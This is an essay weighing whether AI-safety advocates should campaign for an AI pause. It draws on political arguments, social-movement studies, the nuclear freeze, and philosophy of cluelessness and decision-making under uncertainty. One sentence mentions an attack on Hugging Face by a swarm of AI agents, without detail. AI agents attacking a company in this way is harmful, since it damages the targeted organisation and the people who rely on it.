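The botched pause is the most important line in the first case. Leicht, who works on international AI policy, thinks that line outweighs everything else. He wrote *Press Play To Continue* (2026) in response to a bill from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez for a moratorium on building data centres. He opposes a pause in any case, because he thinks AI development has gone luckily so far, in that a few large companies lead it, they depend on infrastructure that governments can track, and democracies control most of the supply chain. But he directs his political argument at people who care only about preventing catastrophe.

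He first argues that support for a pause comes from the populist left and right, and that ideas shared by Sanders and the Republican senator Josh Hawley, such as a cap on credit card interest, have rarely become law. He adds that moderates who want to regulate AI can easily show they aren't hostile to technology by condemning the moratorium, so the campaign could push them away from the advocates' aims.

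If a pause did pass, Leicht expects it to be a bad one. It would need votes from people worried about jobs, the environment and the power of technology companies. Each of these groups has a larger constituency than people worried about extinction, so the safety advocates would lose when the coalition had to trade something away. He thinks the coalition's politicians would pass a national ban and promise to deal with the rest of the world later, because they would want a victory before the presidential primaries and a treaty would take far longer to negotiate. Chips, money and talented people would then gather in other countries, and a single country that refused to join a treaty could become the new centre of development.

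The two halves of this argument weaken each other. If a pause can't win moderate votes, a botched pause is also unlikely, and the campaign's value depends mainly on attention and backlash. If it can win them, the advocates have more political strength than he allows. His case is best understood as a claim that a campaign raises the chance of a botched pause far more than it raises the chance of a treaty. With the invented values above, and ignoring side effects, a campaign's benefits and harms cancel out when it adds 3.3 percentage points to the chance of a botched pause for every point it adds to the chance of a treaty. It does some good at the table's ratio of two to one, but does harm at ten to one.

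There is some evidence for a high ratio. The later Sanders–Casar bill would end its pause when a federal department was ready, which Congress can arrange without any foreign government. On the other hand, a country that wanted to become a haven for AI would still depend on the few firms that make the chips. 80,000 Hours also lists ways for the US to get China to cooperate, including technical briefings, policy concessions and threats. Leicht doubts that America has enough influence left for this, and he expects supply chains to move eventually. He is more likely to be right about a ten-year national pause than about a one-year pause with negotiations already under way.

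An advocate can respond by campaigning explicitly for the treaty and opposing a national bill that lacks one. That would raise the first line of the table relative to the second, but only if the advocate would actually oppose a popular bill labeled a "pause".

### Whether radicals help moderates

Defenders of a demand that is unlikely to pass often say it makes milder demands look reasonable. Sociologists call the effect of a movement's more extreme groups on support for its moderate ones the radical flank effect. It can be positive, if moderates benefit from the contrast, or negative, if the public blames the whole movement for its extremists.

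Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). In two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one about animal rights and one about climate change, participants read about a moderate group and another group in the same movement. The researchers kept the description of the moderates the same and varied how radical the other group was. When the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, participants saw the moderates as less radical, identified with them more and supported them more. A radical agenda without radical tactics did not have this effect.

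That last result matters for "Pause AI" because peaceful protesters who make that demand have a radical agenda but ordinary tactics. The experiments give them little reason to expect their protests to help moderates.

In *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024), Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, disrupted the M25 motorway around London for a week in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, an older and more moderate group, rose from about 50% to about 53%. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth and support it more. The survey followed the same people over time, which is better than comparing two separate samples, but it had no comparison group that the protest had not reached, so something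 else in the news that week could have caused part of the rise.

Both studies measured support for organisations. Someone who becomes more supportive of Friends of the Earth may not vote differently, and legislators may not notice the change. British respondents also had decades to form a view of Friends of the Earth, whereas most people couldn't name a moderate AI safety group, so radicals have no familiar moderate group to make look reasonable.

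Leicht argues on similar grounds that the effect doesn't apply to AI. Moderate Democrats such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman rejected the data-centre moratorium within hours, using labels such as "idiocy" and "China First", rather than offering a gentler version. He adds that dilution does less damage in climate policy, where almost any cut in emissions helps, whereas a diluted pause could be harmful. A moderate borrowing from the pause movement would probably take its popular worries about jobs and leave out its concern about catastrophe.

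His claim that there were no moderates was soon out of date. In July 2026, AI company employees published a letter asking for tools to slow AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counted 1,224 signatures and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter. It asks governments to prepare for a slowdown but doesn't call for one yet, so people could sign it even if they disagreed about whether the time had come. This is a moderate version of what pause advocates want, and it doesn't undermine their goal, because a treaty would need the same tools.

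It is much less clear whether the pause movement helped to produce the letter. Mowshowitz praises the letter for separating "pacing" from older terms such as "pause" and "shutdown". The signatories may have benefited from looking reasonable beside people who wanted to stop AI development. But they may also have had to avoid the word "pause" because the movement had made it controversial, which would be the distancing Leicht predicted. The letter cites the prospect of AI automating AI research, and that could have alarmed its signatories even if nobody had protested.

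Miles had noticed in 2023 that the movement's small size was another obstacle. One organisation had to represent everybody from people like him to people who opposed most technology, so the public couldn't contrast the moderates with the radicals. He wanted self-declared Luddites, people who dislike where technology in general is going, to have their own group so that he could disagree with them publicly.

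### The nuclear freeze

The American campaign for a nuclear freeze is a useful comparison because it made a simple demand that governments never carried out. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an arms control researcher, wrote the *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*. It asked the United States and the Soviet Union to simultaneously stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to carry them. Campaigners shortened this to "freeze".

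In June 1982 as many as a million people rallied in New York. That autumn voters approved the nuclear freeze in most of the states that had it on the ballot. President Ronald Reagan opposed the freeze and said it would lock in a Soviet advantage. Critics of an AI pause similarly say it would lock in the lead of whoever is ahead. In May 1983 the House of Representatives voted 278 to 149 for a freeze resolution that did not bind the president, but the Senate rejected a similar one. Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze, ran for president in 1984 and lost 49 states.

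Yet Reagan had opened talks on reducing long-range weapons in 1982, and he took a more conciliatory tone towards the Soviet Union from January 1984. In 1987 he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The treaty covered far fewer weapons than the freeze would have, but it destroyed existing missiles, while the freeze would only have stopped new ones.

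Historians disagree about how much of this the campaign caused. Lawrence Wittner, in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003), gives the freeze movement and its European counterparts much of the credit for turning Reagan towards arms control. Paul Lettow, in *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005), emphasises that Reagan had long wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons. Gorbachev's part is hard to dispute, and he came to power in 1985, when the American campaign was already past its peak. A cautious estimate is that the movement made it politically damaging for Reagan to refuse to negotiate, and that the treaty also needed a Soviet leader willing to sign it.

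The campaign may also have helped bring about a policy that most of its supporters hated. In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down missiles, partly from space. Frances FitzGerald, in *Way Out There in the Blue* (2000), connects the announcement with his need to answer the anti-nuclear movement. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, the dispute over this plan prevented a much larger agreement on nuclear weapons. If FitzGerald is right, an advocate in 1982 who listed only "freeze" and "no freeze" as outcomes would have missed both the best and the worst things the campaign helped bring about.

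The nuclear freeze campaign is some evidence against Leicht's fear, because a broad movement with a crude slogan did not push Congress into a one-sided national freeze. But the United States and the Soviet Union controlled all the weapons involved and had been negotiating over them since the 1960s, so the public could direct its pressure at an existing process. Negotiators on AI have less to build on, and they would have to restrain companies as well as armies.

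### How dangerous it is to involve the public

Elmore's case for campaigning doesn't depend on winning exactly the pause she would write. Polls after the March 2023 open letter showed that most people favoured a pause, and she realised that the field no longer had to work alone. Politicians see a proposal with such support as less risky to back. She also expects talk of a pause to shift the burden of proof onto AI companies, which would help other safety rules.

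She had worked in animal advocacy, where some groups negotiate with meat companies while others protest against them. A company has more reason to accept the negotiators' terms if the alternative is a public campaign. This is a more plausible mechanism for AI than the contrast the flank experiments measured, because it gives a company or legislator something to lose. But it requires somebody to be ready with terms the company can accept.

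Elmore worried most about politicisation. If one party's leader adopted "Pause AI", the other party's supporters might turn against it overnight. She suggested building a broad and varied coalition to guard against this. But Leicht expects bargaining within such a coalition to produce a botched pause, so reducing one risk may increase the other. The coalition could limit the damage by agreeing beforehand on a few terms that no partner would trade away, though partners with more votes might not accept such a rule.

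Unlike many of her colleagues, Grace thinks that "getting the public involved is not very dangerous". Some of them, she writes, imagine the public as "a kind of wild and crazy god one could awaken", whose intervention could turn out extremely well or extremely badly. Her view fits with her belief that botched regulation will usually just slow AI down. If that delay does little damage, a clumsy public can't do much harm.

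Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist and AI entrepreneur, holds nearly the opposite view. He told Schlott, in *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It*, that he was "terrified" of what the democratic process does when it regulates something people don't understand, particularly out of fear. He expects politicians to use the issue cynically to get elected. Etzioni thinks governments should regulate AI, but he objects to how a frightened public would do it. His worry supports Leicht's prediction of a popular but badly designed pause.

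How much anyone should fear unpredictable politics depends on how things would otherwise go. Leicht likes the present course and doesn't want to "reshuffle the deck". Someone who thinks the present course probably ends in catastrophe has less to lose from a reshuffle. But even that person should prefer a campaign that makes good outcomes more likely over one that merely makes politics less predictable.

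Many people are also already angry about AI, whether or not safety advocates campaign. Schlott notes that ordinary people are picketing data centres, and Transformer cites an NBC News poll in which voters' net view of AI was worse than their view of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. Safety advocates who don't campaign leave other people to direct this anger. Grace's position is therefore stronger than it would have been in 2023, when advocates could more plausibly have kept AI out of politics.

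It is still hard to tell how much a given campaign achieves. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could destroy humanity. Within days he was on national television and politicians were calling for regulation. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* points out that Geoffrey Hinton, Daniel Kokotajlo and others had made similar exits without this effect, and offers no firm explanation for the difference. People may have been reacting to a new mathematical result, to the attack by a swarm of AI agents on the company Hugging Face, or to how much better AI had become. Years of campaigning may also have prepared the audience. Amodei called for a slower pace soon afterwards, citing the attack and the prospect of AI improving itself. This evidence doesn't justify giving campaigners full credit for his call or being sure that they had no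 effect.

The value of one advocate's joining a campaign is the difference between the campaign's value with and without that person. In the first invented case, the campaign was worth −0.2. Suppose an advocate joined and persuaded the organisers to insist on a treaty, so that the campaign added 1.5 points to the chance of the treaty and 1.5 to the chance of the botched pause. The campaign's value would rise to +0.45, so joining would have been worth 0.65 even though the campaign had been harmful. An advocate who only added a well-known name to the existing demand would make a harmful campaign stronger. Miles already had a large audience for his videos, so he also had to count the time and credibility that campaigning would take away from them.

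## Deciding when even the direction of the effect is unclear

In his dialogue with Elmore, Miles complained that with advocacy he could hardly know "the sign of anything". He meant that he could hardly tell whether its effects were good or bad, not only that his estimates were rough. If an advocate can't tell whether a campaign is worth +0.35 or −0.2, they can't decide whether to join it by adding up its effects. Philosophers call it cluelessness when someone has no justified view on whether an act's total consequences are better or worse than the alternative's.

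### Simple and complex cluelessness

James Lenman made the problem well known in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). Even trivial acts affect who will be born. If someone delays a couple by a few seconds, they may conceive a different child, whose actions will then affect other people for as long as there are people. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* set out his argument that the consequences anyone can foresee are a tiny fraction of the actual ones, so if the right act is the one with the best actual consequences, we can almost never know whether an act is right. Lenman thought this refuted that theory, because it would leave us unsure even whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust.

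*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) illustrates the problem with the story of Johann Kühberger, later a musician at Passau cathedral, who reportedly said that he had saved Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube when they were both boys.

The Oxford philosopher Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), argues against assuming that distant effects fade away or cancel out. The effects of a new person's existence don't fade, and random effects don't cancel exactly. If an act has 10,000 independent effects of equal size, each as likely to be good as bad, the total will typically be about 100 times the size of one effect, either good or bad.

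But Greaves thinks a person can ignore such effects when deciding what to do. Helping an old lady across the road and not helping her could each lead to a murderous dictator in the next century. There is no more reason to expect this from one act than from the other, so the possibility adds nothing to the difference in their expected value. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and considers it harmless.

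Complex cluelessness is more serious. It arises when we have specific reasons to expect one act to have better long-term effects than another, specific reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that hands out bednets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives affects the size of the population, and there are reasonable arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so we can't simply assume that they are equally strong.

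A protest creates both kinds of uncertainty. Its organisers can ignore how holding up traffic changes which children people conceive, but they have to consider whether the protest makes a botched national ban more likely, because Leicht has given specific reasons to expect this. Others have given specific reasons to expect the protest to bring a treaty closer, and there is no common scale for comparing a claim about coalition politics with one about Chinese diplomacy. Greaves counts any large government policy decision as a complex case, including decisions about war and taxes. Campaigning for such a policy is even more complex because the campaign has its own side effects.

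Mogensen says there is no good evidence that efforts to protect humanity's long-term future, including spreading awareness of the dangers of AI, achieve their ultimate aims, and that no such evidence is on the way. This claim is too strong for some parts of a campaign, since researchers can measure whether a protest changes opinions or votes. But his claim holds for the most important question, which is whether those votes make human extinction less likely.

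However, cluelessness applies to campaigning against a pause, or signing a petition about taxes, as much as to campaigning for a pause. Greaves points out that people face the same problem when they choose a degree course or decide whether to have children, yet most decide somewhat arbitrarily and without much distress. She suggests that someone paralysed by every such choice would have something close to a mental illness.

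Two replies disagree about how bad the problem is. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which makes even the simple cases troubling. Burch-Brown (2014), in *Clues for Consequentialists*, is more optimistic, arguing on statistical grounds that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even if nobody can trace those of a single act. For advocacy, this would mean looking at how similar campaigns have turned out, though few have opposed a technology as unusual as AI.

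### Believing a range of probabilities

A credence is how probable a person thinks a claim is, from 0 to 1. Miles's 20% is a credence of 0.2. Some philosophers think that when the evidence is this poor, a person should have an imprecise credence, a range such as 10% to 40%, without treating any number within it as the right one.

The table shows how this affects a decision about a pause, using invented chances of catastrophe in three scenarios. In the last column, advocates insist on a verified treaty and oppose any national pause without one. If rivals refuse the treaty, the failed negotiations raise the risk slightly.

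| Scenario | No pause | National pause | Treaty or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals would join a pause | 30% | 15% | 10% |
| Rivals would race on | 30% | 45% | 31% |
| AI is easy to control | 2% | 3% | 2% |

Suppose an advocate gives the last scenario a probability of 20%. The evidence supports anything from 30% to 50% for the first scenario, and the second gets the remainder. Without a pause, the chance of catastrophe is 24.4% throughout that range. With a national pause, it is 27.6% if the first scenario's probability is 30% and 21.6% if it is 50%. The pause lowers the risk only if that probability is above about 41%, which falls within the range.

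Mogensen discusses the maximality rule for such cases, which permits an option unless some other option has a higher expected value at every point in the range. If the advocate can choose only between no pause and a national pause, the rule permits either endorsing the national pause or abstaining. Mogensen thinks nobody can rule it out, though he doesn't insist that it is correct.

This is different from a tie, where any small improvement to one option would make it the better choice. Here, even if the national pause lowered the risk by one more percentage point, the range would still straddle the break-even point and the advocate would still be free to choose either option. Greaves doubts that a rule permitting both options explains why such choices feel so uncomfortable, since a hungry donkey between two equal piles of hay may also choose either and has no reason to agonise. She finds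 it more promising to say that it is indeterminate whether each option is permissible.

The treaty lowers the chance of catastrophe to between 14.7% and 18.9%, which is better than both other options at every point in the range. The advocate should therefore demand the treaty, even though it is unclear whether a national pause would be better than nothing. Someone who feels clueless about "Pause AI" may have compared it only with silence, when comparing it with other demands would have been easier.

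The treaty wins because of the invented numbers for what happens if rivals refuse. Leicht expects a campaign for any pause to end in a national pause, so he would put a figure much closer to 45% in the second row of the last column. At 45%, the treaty option would still beat a national pause across the whole range, but it would beat having no pause only in part of it. The advocate could then either demand the treaty or abstain.

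### Acting on a best guess

An advocate could instead pick the single most reasonable probability for the first scenario and choose the option with the best expected value. If that probability is 45%, a national pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 24.4% to 23.1%, so the advocate would choose it over no pause. If it is 35%, the pause raises the chance to 26.1%, so the advocate would choose no pause.

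The rule works only if a best guess is good enough to act on. Greaves accepts that acting on it may be the correct response to cluelessness. *Should you go with your best guess?* argues against the view that rationality requires a single probability. If beliefs can be indeterminate, people may have no reason to consider most interventions good, bad or exactly neutral for the far future. Two equally informed advocates could guess 35% and 45%, and the rule would put them on opposite sides even though neither could show that the other was mistaken.

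Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, argues that ranges are open to the same charge of arbitrariness as single numbers. If the evidence doesn't favour 41% over 40%, the advocate also has no reason to end the range at 50% rather than 52%. Carr prefers to describe the advocate as uncertain about what to believe.

Another argument for using a single probability relies on a pair of bets devised by the philosopher Adam Elga. In Mogensen's version, one bet pays $15 if a claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, and the other does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a $5 gain. But a person whose credence in the claim ranges from 30% to 70% may turn down each bet separately, because each loses money on average at one end of that range.

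Advocates can make the same mistake by judging each project separately. Technology for checking compliance with a treaty is useful if governments agree to pause AI development, and research on controlling AI during a race is useful if they don't. A funder with no idea which will happen might reject each project because it could be wasted, even though funding both might be worth the cost either way. Advocates who use ranges of probabilities instead of single estimates therefore have to judge their plans as a whole.

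### Doing well in many scenarios

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation proposed a way to plan without agreed probabilities. They look for strategies with little regret across a great many possible futures, where regret is how much worse a strategy does in a given future than the best strategy for that future.

In the table, the regret from having no pause is highest if rivals would have joined one. The chance of catastrophe is then 30%, compared with 10% under a treaty, so the regret is 20 points. A national pause has a maximum regret of 15 points and the treaty only 1, so the rule favours the treaty. If the treaty isn't an option, no pause and a national pause both have a maximum regret of 15 points, and the rule can't choose between them.

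The result depends on which scenarios the advocate includes, because the rule gives unlikely scenarios as much influence as likely ones. Adding a scenario in which a treaty gives a dictator control of the world's computing could make the treaty look terrible.

Miles also had a plan that he thought would do well in most cases. He told Elmore that speeding up and improving alignment research, partly by getting the relevant people to understand the situation, felt "fairly robust". He soon became less sure, because warning AI companies might also encourage them. The plan had looked robust only because he hadn't yet considered that possibility. Even so, testing a plan this way is useful because it shows which scenario the advocate needs to protect against. Here, the scenario is that rivals refuse to join, and the treaty option does well because it avoids a pause in that case.

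### Guarding against the worst

Under the precautionary principle, people should act to prevent a serious harm even without proof that it will happen. Elmore wanted developers to prove their systems safe before going ahead, which is a strong version of the principle. She described herself as more risk-averse than many of her friends, and thought most of the public would also wait longer for AI in exchange for greater safety.

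Legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong precautionary principle forbids the precautions it demands, because they carry risks too. People think the principle gives clear advice only because they notice some risks and overlook others. For example, Germany closed its nuclear plants, and pollution from coal followed.

The precautionary principle supports a pause in AI development if only continuing could lead to catastrophe. But if a pause could let a careless developer build superintelligence first, the principle also counts against pausing, and the possible harm on each side is human extinction. Sunstein accepts a narrower principle, which is to guard against catastrophe when nobody can assign probabilities, but he wants its users to consider the risks of the precaution too. An advocate then has to judge which catastrophe is more likely, although the principle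 was supposed to make that judgment unnecessary.

A stricter version of precaution judges each option only by its worst scenario. By that rule, no pause ranks first in the table at 30% risk, the treaty second at 31% and the national pause last at 45%. The advocate would have to reject the treaty to avoid a 1-point increase in risk if rivals don't cooperate, even though it would reduce risk by 20 points if they do.

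Mogensen considers a milder version that takes every scenario into account but uses the least favourable probabilities in the range. The treaty is best by that rule, at 18.9%, and not pausing beats a national pause. He thinks a person may be this pessimistic but surely isn't rationally required to be. He is right, because the rule leaves out how much better things could go under the most favourable probabilities.

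### Keeping the choice open

Elmore assumed that any pause would eventually end unless society collapsed for other reasons. On that view, the decision is only whether to go ahead now or later, and people who choose to wait can still change their minds. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher formalized this kind of reasoning in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They showed that keeping a choice open has extra value when people may learn more before making an irreversible decision.

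As an example with invented numbers, suppose that continuing to develop AI is irreversible and has a 70% chance of being worth +10 and a 30% chance of being worth −20. Continuing is worth +1 on average. Suppose also that a pause reduces the value by 2 but reveals which case is true, so that people go ahead only if it is safe. The pause is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 2, or +5, so pausing is better even though continuing is worthwhile on average.

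If people learn nothing from the pause, they face the same gamble afterwards and have lost 2 to the delay, which leaves −1. If *r* is the chance that the pause reveals the answer, the pause is worth 6*r* − 1, which is more than the +1 from continuing only if *r* is greater than a third. Hanson doubts that researchers would learn much from a pause, and an advocate who agrees with him should therefore give reversibility little weight.

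American microbiologists tried something like this in mid-1974, when a large group of them agreed to halt research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) reports that the moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where participants broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. But the researchers could settle the matter largely among themselves, and they weren't spending hundreds of billions of dollars on the work they stopped.

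A rule of choosing the more reversible option favours a pause only if the pause is easier to undo than continued development. Legislators can repeal a pause, but the country might not regain a lead in AI that it lost during the pause, and patients who died waiting for a treatment the pause delayed can't be brought back. A pause that expires on a fixed date unless legislators renew it fits the rule better than an open-ended one.

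Endorsing a demand is also only partly reversible. Miles could put down his sign and say he had changed his mind, but he couldn't undo one political party's decision to adopt the slogan or the other party's decision to oppose it.

### Silence as a default

If the range permits both endorsing and abstaining, an advocate can't assume that silence does no harm, because abstaining also has effects. In the table, the chance of catastrophe without a pause is as high as 30%, and someone who could have lowered it and chose not to has affected the outcome. Being unable to tell which option is better gives an advocate no more reason to abstain than to endorse.

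The best defence of silence is that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Most people accept this in some form. A driver who runs someone over has done something worse than a passer-by who fails to pull someone out of the road. Advocates who demand a pause that backfires have helped to cause harm, whereas those who stay silent when a pause would have helped have only failed to prevent it.

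Advocates can ask how much worse causing harm would have to be than failing to prevent it for silence to be the better choice. Suppose a harm they cause counts *k* times as much as an equal harm they fail to prevent. With Miles's 20% chance of harm, and with harm and benefit of equal size, endorsing is still better on average unless *k* is more than 4. If the harm would be twice the benefit, the threshold falls to 2. Someone who thinks the distinction is important could reasonably choose silence in the second case, but would have to give it a lot of weight to do so in the first.

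The distinction also weakens when harm passes through other people's free choices. MIT OpenCourseWare notes that in ordinary speech we often treat someone else's voluntary act as breaking the chain of causes. An advocate's words would do harm only after legislators had passed a law and, in the worst case, a rival developer had built something reckless. The advocate asked for the law and so shares some responsibility for it, but most of the blame for the rival's recklessness belongs to the rival, because the advocate wanted to prevent it.

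In *The Paralysis Argument* (2021), William MacAskill and Andreas Mogensen challenge the distinction between causing harm and failing to prevent it. A person who drives to the shops changes the timing of other people's journeys, and so in the long run causes some deaths and prevents others. If deaths that people cause count for more than deaths they prevent, the harm from almost every trip outweighs the good, and everyone should do as little as possible. That conclusion is absurd, so defenders of the distinction need to limit it, perhaps to harms that people have a specific reason to expect.

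Even with such a limit, an advocate who endorses a pause would have to worry about handing the lead to a careless developer, a harm that many people have predicted in detail. But an advocate who stays silent can also predict in detail what a race might lead to. The distinction between causing and allowing harm gives the first harm more weight, but the second still counts. This is a reason to require a somewhat better case for endorsing a policy than for abstaining, but it doesn't justify treating silence as safe regardless of the estimated harms.

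### The unilateralist's curse

An advocate who leans towards endorsing a policy may worry about being the only one who is mistaken. Bostrom and colleagues call a version of this problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises when each of several people can take an action that affects everyone, whether or not the others agree. Even if they all want what is best for everyone, the person who most overestimates the action's value is the one who takes it.

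Suppose an action has a true value of −1. Five groups each estimate its value, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. Each group acts if its own estimate is positive, which requires an error above +1, or half a standard deviation. The chance of that is about 31%, so the chance that none of the five acts is 0.69 to the fifth power, or about 16%. Although each group would probably decide correctly, there is about an 84% chance that at least one takes the harmful action.

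One remedy is for each group to become more cautious as the number of groups grows. Bostrom and colleagues model a case in which the true value of acting and the errors in agents' estimates both have a standard deviation of 1. A lone agent should act if its estimate is above zero. With two agents, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. Groups can also share their information, or follow a majority vote even if they still think the majority is wrong.

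Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support such deference. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which exposed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought nobody should leak them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue against the whole idea. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons.

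A campaign for a pause only partly meets the conditions for the curse. Without anyone's permission, a single group can provoke a backlash, give the word "pause" a bad reputation or get one party to adopt the issue. But it can't pause AI without persuading legislators, who can refuse. If the action in the example required three of the five groups to agree, the chance of it happening would fall from 84% to 17%, and if it required all five, to 0.3%.

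These figures overstate the protection because they assume that everyone judges independently. A campaign tries to change what legislators think, so if it succeeds, they may repeat the advocates' mistake. Advocates' errors aren't independent either, since many advocates read the same forums. If all five groups always made the same error, they would all act or all refrain, and the chance of a harmful action would be 31%. That is much better than 84%, but agreement among the five would then be no more reassuring than the opinion of one.

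When everyone must agree, the curse works in the opposite direction, because one pessimist can block something good. Bostrom and colleagues include treaties and vetoes among these cases. If five countries with the same errors as before all had to approve a treaty with a true value of +1, at least one would reject it 84% of the time. Countries are therefore quite likely to reject a verified international pause even if it would be good, and unlikely to adopt one that would be harmful.

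The curse applies more directly to AI companies than to campaigners, because a company can build a dangerous system without persuading anyone else. If five companies judged a system in the same way as the groups in the example, and its true value was −1, there would be an 84% chance that at least one would build it. This is an argument for rules that bind all AI companies.

The curse matters most for advocates when they are about to start something new. Miles would have been joining protests that others had already organised, so much of any backlash would have happened anyway. Someone who wants to launch a new slogan or put a bill before Congress should first find out whether others have considered the same idea and dropped it. People who decide against a campaign rarely publish their reasons, so the advocate will usually have to ask them.

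## Finding out what audiences take from a slogan

A slogan's takeaway is what people believe or want after seeing or hearing it, which may differ from its words. Elmore defended demanding a pause that might backfire by saying that people who see "Pause AI" take away the belief that AI is dangerous and that there is a solution they could feasibly support, rather than a policy. If she is right, it matters less that a good policy won't fit on a sign, because few people would have taken in the policy anyway. If she is wrong, "Pause AI" might win support for a kind of pause she doesn't want, or put people off rules they would otherwise have accepted.

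Her claim contains several predictions, and some could be true while others are false. One is that people will remember roughly what the sign asked for. Others are that they will come to see AI as more dangerous, believe that somebody could do something about it, and become more willing to support particular policies, such as a treaty or compulsory safety tests. The last is that they won't draw conclusions the advocate would regret, for instance that the protesters want to switch off medical software. If "Pause AI" only made people more afraid, Miles's "Careful Now" might have worked just as well, and he would not have had to endorse anything he doubted.

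### How much of a message survives

Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, suggested as a rule of thumb in *You Get About Five Words* (Arnold, 2019) that an organiser has about five words to coordinate thousands of people. By comparison, two colleagues who talk for three hours every working day exchange about 4.3 million words a year and can clear up misunderstandings as they go. An organiser might persuade ten people to read a couple of books, a hundred to read several blog posts and a thousand to read one post. Arnold warned at the start that all his numbers were made up or poorly sourced.

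Daniel Filan, who reviewed the post, accepted its main idea that as an audience grows, it includes more people who won't work to understand a message and can't ask questions about it. But he saw no support for a limit of five words rather than ten, or for one that begins at thousands of people rather than millions. *You get about.… how many words exactly?* (Arnold, 2026) includes their exchange. In it, Arnold credits the idea to Catherine Olsson and suggests that the limit comes from working memory, the handful of items a person can hold in mind at once. When Filan questions this, Arnold concedes that one item can contain more than one word. "Yes in my backyard", the slogan of people who want more housing, is a single idea to anyone who already knows it. The number five therefore deserves little trust, though the general pattern is plausible.

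Arnold thinks a message shrinks further when people pass it on, because they have to combine it with their own ideas. "ML-based superintelligence would kill everyone" becomes "AI will kill us" and then "AI doom". Qualifications seem especially likely to disappear. A commenter gives the example of "Mury", a Polish protest song based on a Catalan one about overthrowing oppressors. The Polish version added a warning that people can use the language of liberation to oppress others. Polish protesters took up the song but mostly skipped the warning, which frustrated the song's author.

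"Pause AI" is short enough for people to repeat intact, but Elmore expects them to take away much more than those two words say. They would have to infer most of it themselves. They could do so easily enough, since people rarely march to stop something they consider harmless or ask for something they consider impossible. But what they infer depends on what they already believe, so advocates have little control over it. Someone who knows AI mainly as a homework helper may conclude that the protesters want to ban it, and someone who dislikes protesters may conclude that the danger is imaginary.

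### The protest at Meta

Elmore's September 2023 protest against Meta's release of model weights confused many people. Some disliked its activist tone, while others found it too technical. She concluded that in a heated debate, people will misunderstand any message that leaves room for misunderstanding.

Elmore's message was also less simple than she thought. Her announcement, *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation*, called on Meta to take "responsible release" seriously and to stop the "irreversible proliferation" of weights. The press notice, which insideHPC ran as *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023), combined the same two demands. A reader could easily take "responsible release" to mean publishing the weights with better safeguards, but Elmore objected that anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards.

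One of the original messages was worse. It accused Meta of free-riding on the open-source community's goodwill, because its Llama models weren't truly open source. A critic commenting on the announcement pointed out that this was the exact opposite of the other complaints. Another commenter imagined a company giving in to such an accusation, and the protesters returning a week later to say things were now even worse. Elmore agreed that the point was "maybe too subtle for a protest" and removed it where she could. Advocates can check any slogan by asking whether they would be happy if the authority took it at face value and complied.

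A commenter who had worked in animal advocacy was less worried about precision. They guessed that most of the public would hear any of these messages as "X company's AI work = bad", and thought that was enough to put pressure on the company. In their view, precision would matter later, when advocates talked to legislators and the company. This resembles Elmore's view of "Pause AI", but here the public's takeaway is cruder and includes no remedy.

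The episode is weak evidence about ordinary passers-by because Elmore heard mostly from people who cared enough to reply, including hostile open-source developers, and some of them may have misread her on purpose. beSpacific's *Protesters Decry Meta's "Irreversible Proliferation" of AI* quotes a report in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum that stated the demand correctly, though it presented the protest as one side of a dispute about open-source AI. Still, opponents clearly found more to twist in a demand about a mechanism than they would have in "Pause AI", and Elmore said she felt much happier with the pause message afterwards.

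Miles worried that people would hear "Pause AI" as a call to halt all AI. In 2023 that was close to what Elmore meant, but PauseAI US now wants to pause only frontier AI, so someone who hears a call to halt all AI has misunderstood it. Before researchers can count misunderstandings, they have to get the advocates to write down what they mean by the slogan.

### What people heard in "defund the police"

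After a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd in May 2020, American protesters took up the slogan "defund the police". Pollsters asked about both the slogan and the policies behind it, so it is one of the best-documented tests of how people respond to a short demand.

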